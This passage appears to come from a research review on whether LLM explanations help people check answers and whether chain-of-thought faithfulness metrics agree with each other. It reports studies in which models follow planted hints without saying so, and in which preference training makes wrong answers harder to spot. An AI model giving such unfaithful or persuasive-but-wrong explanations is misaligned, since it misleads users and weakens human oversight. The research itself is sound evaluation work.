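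The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be due to chance. When the language models couldn't reason first, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. An explanation probably helps most when a rater can't work out the answer alone. These students had passed a mathematics test to take part, so they could often work out the answers themselves.

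### Whether better models are easier to check

Zhu and colleagues followed two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last two columns show how often raters reached the correct verdict when they had the explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers, rejected at first | Right answers, rejected at first |
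|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 0.737 | 90% | 63% |
| After supervised training | 66% | 0.854 | 87% | 87% |
| After preference training | 82% | 0.823 | 82% | 89% |
| Final model | 88% | 0.839 | 83% | 90% |

Preference training teaches a model to write the kind of answer that judges prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error. They conclude that training improves accuracy while verifiability stays flat or falls.

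Their full results are more favourable to training than that. v_bal rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 from the base version to the final version of both models on all four question sets. The final version scored below the version with supervised training alone only on GSM8K. But the improvement came mainly from right answers. Raters who had at first correctly rejected a wrong answer were less likely to reject it again after reading the final version's explanation than after reading the base version's. This was true in all eight comparisons, though the difference was small in some.

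They then compared seven models on five question sets. The most accurate models usually had some of the lowest scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had 78% accuracy and a v_bal of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 had 96% accuracy and a v_bal of 0.569. When raters had at first accepted a wrong answer from Llama, its explanation led them to the correct verdict 60% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

Llama 4 Maverick is one exception. It was right 90% of the time on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and had the highest v_bal there (0.833). The score is also less reliable when accuracy is high. Qwen3 got 98% of the same problems right, so half of its v_bal of 0.516 depends on the 2% it got wrong. Those few mistakes may be unusually hard to spot however they are explained, and some could be errors in the gold labels. The comparison is good evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee verifiability,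 but weaker evidence that better models write more misleading explanations.

### Rewriting the explanation

Rewriting an explanation while keeping the answer avoids this problem, because the mistakes stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tried several kinds of rewriting on answers from three small models.

Changing the style of explanations to numbered steps, formal wording or simpler wording lowered v_bal on GSM8K in every case, by up to 0.08, and had small, mixed effects on MATH500. The "reflect-and-rephrase" method instead adds information. A model compares the explanation with other attempts at the same question and rewrites it to show where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but not reliably on factual questions, perhaps because a model can find inconsistencies in a calculation but needs an outside source to detect a false fact.

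For factual questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and added its objections in brackets. This "oracle-rephrase" method raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. It seems closer to adding a second opinion than to improving the explanation, because the reader gets a stronger model's objections to the claims but no more information about why the first model made them.

Making uncertain explanations sound uncertain hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by the model's confidence and hedged those with the lowest confidence. The gains were mostly below 0.02. Hedging all the answers or none usually worked best, whereas hedging only some should have been best if the method worked.

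This seems to contradict *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, 301 people read models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated it with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more realistic and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

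The choice of questions may explain the difference. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the model's confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, which meant the wording could convey useful information. Zhu and colleagues chose questions at random and found that the models often failed to detect their own errors. Their raters also gave yes-or-no verdicts, which a phrase like "I'm not sure" may not change even though it can slightly lower a probability estimate.

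### People deciding with a model's advice

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would improve their results. They ran studies with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were judging the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

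People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and stated confidence did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's chosen answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy in those cases, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

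Three experiments from 2026 tested explanations written by language models.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and specifications and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw its reasons.

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to check, along with a Qwen model's verdicts, half of which were correct. People could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty. The control group saw a vacuous rationale, a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents per claim. The study is also part of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language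 Models with Varied Explanations*.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60% of the answers were correct. A separate group of 20 people received each form of help.

| Study | Explanation | Right advice accepted, without → with | Wrong advice rejected, without → with |
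|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | Reasons for the advice | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, claims | Reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, claims | Reasons for uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Reasons for the answer | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

The last column means slightly different things in each study. Warren and colleagues include everyone who chose to do more research, while Cohen and colleagues count a rejection only if the person then found the correct answer.

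In the car study, the increase in accepting right advice was statistically significant, but the small fall in rejecting wrong advice could be chance. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, but Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people became better at judging the advice. The most successful group was right 66.9% of the time, while following the AI every time would have given 75%. When people overrode the advice, it was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong.

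Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. People followed the overall advice more when these two agreed, seemingly taking the agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. Across all cars, showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

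None of the differences between explanations in the fact-checking study was statistically significant. In all three groups, people accepted right verdicts 37 to 39 points more often than wrong ones. They said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But 83% of people in the control group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with real explanations. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the checking, with no measurable harm in this study.

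Only the LSAT explanations clearly improved both rates. People's accuracy was 72.5% with them and 48.5% with the answer alone, and no other form of help brought people above the AI's 60%. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability of each option corrected 38%. With 20 people per group, that difference was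 not quite statistically significant.

### Finding mistakes and answering without advice

People may judge an answer by looking for a mistake in the reasoning, so the layout of the reasoning could matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong tested six layouts on 50 people. GPT-5 had solved every problem correctly, and the researchers planted one mistake in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

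| Layout | Preferred overall | Found the planted mistake | Reported a mistake in a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular layout was much worse for finding mistakes than a plain chain of thought. The difference in false alarm rates is less certain, because each person judged each layout only once in this part of the study, so 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent about two and five people. The most popular layout also led by only two votes. Finding a faulty step isn't the same as judging the answer, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right result.

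In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether rationales help people answer questions themselves. People answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The researchers called a rationale "useful" if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, "not useful" if the second answer was wrong, and "unsure" if both answers were right. For GPT-3 and two T5 models, 18% of rationales were useful and 35% were not useful on StrategyQA, compared with 15% and 55% on a set of school science questions. Whether the model had answered correctly barely predicted which category its rationale fell into.

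The low figures are partly due to how usefulness is defined. A rationale can't count as useful to someone who already knows the answer, and "not useful" covers rationales that misled people as well as those that merely failed to help. A rationale can also be useful without being true. One rationale dated the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but still led people to conclude correctly that Al Capone could have read works from that movement.

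### Why the results conflict

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, people have to solve it to check, but if the AI also draws the path, they can check it in seconds. If the AI instead claims to have found the nearest of three exits, one path doesn't help much, because people need to see the shortest path to each exit. Highlighting the words that influenced a verdict on a film review helps even less, since the AI may have relied on real praise and overlooked the reviewer's conclusion.

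Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, only three showed such an improvement, and in those three it also occurred without explanations. The link between checking and better performance is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known.

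Their theory accounts for much of the newer evidence. A buyer can confirm that a car has high mileage, but mileage alone doesn't establish what the car is worth. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. In the fact-checking study, everyone could open the evidence, so explanations could add little.

The RAVEN results are harder to explain, because everything needed to check an answer is visible there too. The reason may be the effort that checking takes. People who read that shapes rotate from panel to panel still have to find the shapes and follow the rotation, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

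The two LSAT studies conflict more directly, since Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question. The studies' different baselines probably don't explain the conflict. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with the AI's confidence, while Cohen and colleagues mainly compared them with the answer alone, but people in Cohen and colleagues' study who saw the probability of each option were right only 47.0% of the time.

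The two studies used different explanations. Bansal and colleagues adapted theirs from a test-preparation book and kept them to two sentences at most. The book didn't defend wrong options, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each of them. When Cohen and colleagues reused these texts, accuracy was 55.5%, far below the 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations. A person deliberately defending a wrong option can hide its weak point, whereas a model that has made a real mistake may leave the faulty step visible. If so, explanations could become less helpful as models get better at defending their wrong answers. But Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

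## How far the faithfulness measures agree

Two tests that are both said to measure faithfulness can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose a prompt contains a note naming the refrigerator as the answer, and the model writes, "The note says refrigerator, so I'll go with that." This explanation passes the hint test because it mentions the note. It would probably fail the filler-token test, in which a researcher replaces the model's sentence with dots, because the model can still read the note and will probably give the same answer.

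Researchers can check faithfulness tests in three ways. They can compare the tests with one another, which reveals conflicts but not which test is right. They can try the tests on cases built so that the true cause is known. Or they can train a model to do better on one test and see whether its scores on the others also rise.

### Two measures of the same explanations

Faithfulness measures conflicted with each other before the current interest in chains of thought began. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes such conflicts for explanations of models that classify tabular data. In their reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava found that most chains of thought were unfaithful by the hint test, which didn't match the results from filler tokens or unlearning.

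Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, quantified the conflict between two existing faithfulness measures. They were studying in-context learning, in which a model sees a few solved examples in its prompt before it answers a new question. They scored the models' explanations with both measures to find out whether examples with more faithful explanations help more.

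The first measure, from a framework called LExT, is the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model writes about it
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another option
- whether the model notices that it lacks information when important words are missing from the question

Dhaini and colleagues counted the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. The other measure is a single self-consistency test. The model slightly edits its explanation to support another option, then answers the same question in a new session that includes the edited explanation. If it switches to that option, the original explanation counts as faithful.

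The two measures overlap, since one of LExT's three parts is close to the self-consistency test. Yet across four models and six datasets, including ECQA and e-SNLI, they gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations on average. The more lenient measure differed between datasets but was the same for all the models within each dataset.

Some of this conflict comes from the cut-off, which lets LExT pass only a quarter of the explanations. If the self-consistency test passes three-quarters, the two must disagree on at least half, even if they would rank every explanation in the same order. Over a whole dataset, the direction of disagreement shows only whether the self-consistency test passes more or less than a quarter. Comparing rankings would have given better evidence.

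The solved examples were questions that the model had originally got wrong, and Dhaini and colleagues had it write new explanations for the gold label. Since the model hadn't given that answer, it isn't obvious what process the explanations could be faithful to.

The choice of measure still mattered in practice. On average overall, choosing examples by either measure raised accuracy by about 1 point over choosing them at random. On school arithmetic, however, choosing by LExT raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, while choosing by the other measure lowered it by 0.3. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with one measure and by 40.5 with the other.

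### Edited facts

To find out which measures are right, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created some by changing one copy of a model to treat as true the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first copy's answer but not for the second's.

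A measure scores a point when it rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, and half a point for a tie. The average is called diagnosticity, a term from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Random guessing gives an average of 0.5. The table shows the scores for measures of chains of thought, on the fact-checking task and averaged over all four tasks and both models.

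| Measure | Facts, Qwen 2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Average of all eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Zaman and Srivastava say in their abstract that filler tokens is the best measure overall, but these results don't support that. The measure did very well with Qwen on facts, but with Gemma it rated the wrong explanation higher 72% of the time. Even with Qwen, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.46 when they changed the model's parameters instead of putting the false fact in the prompt, which was their main way of "editing" the models. Paraphrase was the steadiest measure and did significantly better than guessing in five of eight results, but no measure did so on questions that took several steps of reasoning.

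They also report that measures with a continuous score do much better than those with a yes-or-no verdict, which mostly scored close to zero. That comparison is doubtful. A yes-or-no measure will often give both explanations the same verdict, and each tie should earn half a point under the stated rule. Scores near zero suggest that ties earned nothing.

The method depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether each edited model predicted its own explanation better than the other one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. CC-SHAP's best result, 0.94 with Gemma, comes from the analogy task.

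### Tasks that reveal their steps

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used unmodified models and designed tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps must have produced them. In an invented example, a prompt gives each storage place a random code number and asks for double the code of the right place. If the refrigerator's code is 417 and the model answers 834, it almost certainly used 417, whatever reasoning it gives.

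The BonaFide benchmark has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most existing measures performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones. They were also strongly biased towards one verdict and did worse on longer chains. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps. These results came from two different measures. Neither did well in the other setting, and both were very expensive to run.

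Part of the benchmark uses misleading hints. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), which uses 1,016 chains from this part, reports that each hint points to a wrong answer and that the benchmark keeps only chains that end in that answer. As in other hint tests, a chain counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. By this standard, 87.5% are unfaithful.

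A measure that looks for something other than acknowledgement will do badly on these chains by design. Zaman and Srivastava would object that missing hint words don't prove a chain unfaithful. The objection is weaker here than in ordinary hint tests, because a model that gives the same wrong answer the hint suggests was probably following the hint, so a chain that doesn't mention it omits the main cause. Still, the benchmark's "ground truth" includes a particular view of what faithfulness requires.

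### A measure that ranked two models backwards

The same issue arises in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, whose three requirements for a faithful chain of thought include necessity, meaning that the answer must depend on the text. Its measure of necessity, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities in two conditions:

KL-Nec = D(p(answer | prompt, reasoning) ‖ p(answer | prompt))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In the second condition, the researchers stop the model from attending to its reasoning while it answers. If the probabilities shift a lot, the answer depended on the reasoning.

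The researchers checked this and other measures on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four leading language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains of thought did so in 89.4% of cases and those of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model in 54.3%, so the measures should have scored Qwen as more faithful.

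Two kinds of measure agreed on which model was more faithful. One measured how uncertain an outside model remained about the answer after reading only the reasoning. The other used gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each part of the text would affect the answer. KL-Nec gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. The researchers conclude that KL-Nec is biased and shouldn't be used alone to judge which model is more faithful.

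That may be right, but KL-Nec may also have measured necessity correctly. The hint is still in the prompt when the reasoning is blocked, so a model can openly say that it is following a hint and still not need that text to reach its answer, as in the refrigerator example. The paper calls its three requirements logically independent, so a model that is better at acknowledging hints needn't depend more on its text. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck, so the success of the other measures is weak evidence too.

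The paper's training experiments are more encouraging. In one, models learned arithmetic from prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. The researchers then tried four changes to training that discourage the model from taking the answer straight from the prompt. All four led it to mention the guess much more often, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved. So measures that can conflict when used to compare models may change together when training alters how one model uses its reasoning.

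### Training on one measure and testing on the others

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method they call FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one faithfulness measure. They then train the model on the highest-scoring chain, in some runs with the lowest-scoring one as an example of what to avoid, and score the trained model on all the measures.

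The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its six measures were Lanham and colleagues' four edits to the text, CC-SHAP, and unlearning. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the study used it only for testing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A text edit | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
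| A text edit | A different text edit | 96 of 144 |

If training on one measure had no effect on the others, about half of the results would still improve by chance. Against that baseline, transfer between unlearning and the text-based measures is clear, while transfer from one text edit to another is surprisingly modest. The gains were also small. On one set of questions, training on text edits raised the unlearning score by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training directly on unlearning raised it by about 0.05.

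The clearest conflict was that training on added mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues point out that a model scores well on paraphrase by keeping its answer when the wording changes, while the other three edits reward it for reacting to changes. A model that simply became more sensitive to its text would improve on those three and get worse on paraphrase.

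Combining the parameter changes from two separately trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B had a similar result. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.15 after training on early answering alone, but to 0.38 when that copy was combined with one trained on filler tokens. On the paraphrase measure, where the ideal score is zero, all six combinations tested were further from zero than the original model.

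Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is valid. If two scores rise together, the model may have become more faithful, or a change in its behavior unrelated to faithfulness may have raised both.

### One property or several?

The measures may be noisy estimates of one property. This would explain why scores often rise together in training and why most measures do so poorly when the cause is known. It also fits the recommendation from Dhaini and colleagues to treat disagreement as measurement uncertainty. If so, anyone quoting a single faithfulness score should give a wide margin of error, and averaging several measures would help.

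Alternatively, the measures may capture different properties. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues for this after finding that even the hint test's results depend on the program that decides whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Some programs look for a mention of the hint and others for a statement that the answer depended on it. Their results differed most when the hint was a user's opinion, since a model can politely mention an opinion without saying that it was persuaded. On this view, averaging the measures would be a mistake, though each score could still be accurate under a narrower name. For example, "acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where it changed the answer" is a clear claim about Qwen3-8B, but "89.4% faithful" could lead readers to assume that the model also needed its reasoning.

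The second view explains the specific conflicts better. Random error wouldn't make the paraphrase score fall in most cases when a model trains on added mistakes, and it probably doesn't explain KL-Nec's significant result in the opposite direction. But the properties are probably related, because training on unlearning improves the other scores so consistently.

But more precise names won't make the measures accurate. The filler tokens test may measure only dependence on the text, yet its score in Zaman and Srivastava's experiment still fell from 0.82 to 0.28 when the model changed. Someone who quotes a score from such a test therefore has to say which property the test is meant to measure and how well it has detected that property in similar models when the answer was known.

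## How explanation scores relate to accuracy

Explanation measures that capture different properties may relate to accuracy in different ways. GPT-3 and LaMDA had similar REV scores despite an 18-point gap in accuracy, but that was one comparison on one dataset. Results from studies with more models and tasks conflict even on whether accurate answers come with better or worse explanations.

### RFEval's weak trend

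RFEval, which inserts a flawed argument into a model's reasoning, gives each of 12 models a faithfulness score on each of seven tasks. Han and colleagues saw a shallow trend when they plotted these scores against accuracy. The trend disappeared once they controlled for model and task, leaving a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

The control matters because faithfulness varies so much between tasks and between models. One version of MiMo-7B scored 7% on mathematics and 86% on law. On logic, scores ranged from 9% for the larger gpt-oss model to 89% for Qwen3-32B. Such differences can create a correlation by themselves, as in these invented scores:

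| | Law: accuracy | Law: faithfulness | Code: accuracy | Code: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 85% | 64% | 45% | 24% |
| Model C | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.97 across all six pairs of scores but zero within each task. The overall correlation is high only because law is both the easier task and the one with more faithful reasoning. Han and colleagues' control removes such average differences between tasks and between models.

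The interval still allows for a modest relationship. If the correlation were 0.31, accuracy would account for about 10% of the remaining variation in faithfulness. The data are equivalent to about 74 independent points, and a study of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time.

The control also narrows the question to whether a model that does unusually well on a task, given its general ability and the task's difficulty, is also unusually faithful on that task. A buyer might want to know whether more accurate models are more faithful overall, and a user might want to know whether a particular correct answer is likely to have a faithful explanation. RFEval is also an odd choice for studying the link between accuracy and faithfulness, because every inserted argument supports a wrong answer, so a model that openly adopts the argument is what Han and colleagues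 call "faithfully wrong".

### Human labels for single answers

FaithCoT-Bench (October 2025) has labels for individual answers. Shen and colleagues collected chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 378 questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Two specialists labelled each chain separately, discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), as one would expect after discussion.

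The annotators called a chain unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. The annotators were told to ignore whether the answer was correct.

The annotators could judge only from the text, however, and some of their labels are debatable. In one example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model reasons that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it never stood for a phrase, and chooses the correct option. The annotators marked this chain as unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it contains no obvious reversal.

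| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

All four combinations of faithful or unfaithful chains with right or wrong answers are common. Shen and colleagues write that the three smaller groups make up nearly 40% of the chains, but the share calculated from their counts is 49%. The phi coefficient between faithfulness and correctness is 0.29. They call this a weak association, which is a fair description of the coefficient, but an unfaithful chain was still more than twice as likely when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

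The two stronger models, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, did better, producing 206 and 182 of the correct, faithful chains. Llama and Qwen produced 78 and 63 of the wrong, unfaithful ones. Shen and colleagues also give an example of the opposite pattern in algebra, where Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful chains (26% against 22%). With about 100 questions per model, the four-point difference in unfaithful chains could easily be due to chance.

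They also argue that models' explanations tend to reveal mistakes in logic and algebra, but to be misleading when the models lack knowledge. Their counts provide little support for this. Among wrong answers, 84 chains on logic and algebra were faithful and 81 were unfaithful (51% faithful), compared with 105 faithful and 123 unfaithful chains on misconceptions and biomedicine (46% faithful). The unfaithful counts were calculated by subtracting the reported figures from the totals.

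Difficulty may explain part of the overall correlation. On the logic questions, 18% of chains were unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. A hard problem can lead a model to both a wrong answer and a broken argument, without either causing the other.

### A metric that ranked chains backwards

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked automatic tests against a later release of these human labels, which has 1,303 fully labelled chains. This release contains only 107 unfaithful chains with correct answers, down from 185. The share of unfaithful chains that accompany wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%, and phi, calculated from the counts, rose from 0.29 to 0.35. The strength of the correlation therefore depends partly on which release a researcher uses.

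The main test they examined removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

score = average over steps of |p(answer | full reasoning) − p(answer | reasoning without that step)|

Suppose a model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.90 after three steps of reasoning. When each step is removed in turn, the probability is 0.85, 0.60 and 0.90. The score is the average change, (0.05 + 0.30 + 0) / 3, or about 0.12. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain, because the answer depends more on the stated steps.

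Angdembay and colleagues compared the scores with the labels using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful chain gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result well below that means the test contains information but tends to score unfaithful chains higher. The table also includes GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which was given each question and chain but not the gold label.

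| Chains | Step removal | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Correct answers | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Wrong answers | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The step-removal results cover the 633 chains from Llama and Qwen that had all the automatic scores. The test was uninformative for wrong answers, where the confidence interval includes 0.5, and clearly inverted for correct ones.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the test measures how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. The score is low when a model has solved the problem, because it can work out the answer again if a step is missing. If the model has instead written a justification for an answer it couldn't derive, removing a step may change the answer and raise the score. Lanham and colleagues had expected the opposite, that an answer settled in advance would stay the same when the reasoning was changed. Both can happen,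 and which is more common probably depends on whether the model could have solved the problem unaided.

A second experiment supports the suggestion, but not independently. Angdembay and colleagues collected chains that did not mention a hint, even though the hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right. Step removal again tended to score these unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. But the faithful chains came from problems the models had solved without help, so low scores for them were expected.

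Whether the answer was wrong predicted the human labels with an AUROC of 0.70. Only the judge clearly beat this; the automatic metrics did not, even with their scores reversed where that helped. However, the annotators could probably tell which answers were right, and this may have influenced their labels. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the difference between correct and wrong answers remains with a second set of labels from the benchmark. This is limited reassurance, because the two sets agree in 96% of cases.

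The choice of measure can reverse the relationship between faithfulness and accuracy. Chains with correct answers are more often faithful according to the human labels, but they appear less faithful when measured by step removal, with an average score of about 0.27, compared with 0.39 for chains with wrong answers.

### Accuracy in disguise

A related measure has a stronger link to accuracy. Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović applied this measure to three families of open models on eight multiple-choice tests.

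They first had to deal with weak models that favour one letter. A model that nearly always picks A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, whatever its reasoning contains. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without reasoning and counted how often the model chose the same letter:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

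Before this correction, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in unfaithfulness across models and tests. Afterwards, it accounted for 74%, and the more accurate models looked less faithful. Bentham and colleagues doubt the measure rather than conclude that accurate models explain themselves badly, because a score that follows accuracy so closely seems too simple to capture faithfulness. They suggest that a capable model may already hold the facts from a chain of thought in its parameters and use them without writing them down. Tutek and colleagues later tested this possibility by making models unlearn individual steps.

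The correction probably creates part of this correlation. Take two invented models on questions with four options:

| | Always picks A without reasoning | Always picks the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Answers unchanged by reasoning | 90% | 90% |
| Letters unchanged by shuffling | 100% | 25% |
| Normalised unfaithfulness | 0.90 | 3.60 |

Shuffling usually moves the right option to a new letter, so an accurate model changes its letter more often than a biased one. The denominator falls as accuracy rises, so the normalised score goes up even if reasoning affects both models equally. This is another reason not to use the normalised score to measure faithfulness, but it also makes the 74% poor evidence that accurate models are less faithful. The analysis also pools different models and tests, without the controls that removed the trend in RFEval.

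### Using flawed reasons to find wrong answers

A correlation with accuracy can also be useful. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) checked whether explanations were factual, meaning that they matched the passage the model had been given, and consistent, meaning that they supported the model's answer. One passage said that the chapters of a manga series had been collected in 24 volumes. Asked how many chapters the series had, the model explained that there were 64 and answered "64". This explanation was consistent but not factual.

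They built simple puzzles in which a program could check both properties. A passage might state that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, among other facts, and then ask who hangs out with a student. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered these in two formats. The percentages that Ye and Durrett report imply the following:

| InstructGPT explains | Correct when the explanation is factual | Correct when it isn't | Phi |
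|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | 93% | 14% | 0.79 |
| Before answering | 67% | 35% | 0.29 |

For the same model on the same kind of puzzle, the correlation is strong when the explanation comes after the answer and weak when it comes first. Consistency probably explains the difference. In a consistent explanation, the statements together establish the answer, so if they are true, the answer must be right. Explanations written after the answer were consistent 95% of the time, so a wrong answer nearly always came with a false statement. Those written first were consistent only 65% of the time, and the model could state two true facts and then give an answer that didn't follow from them.

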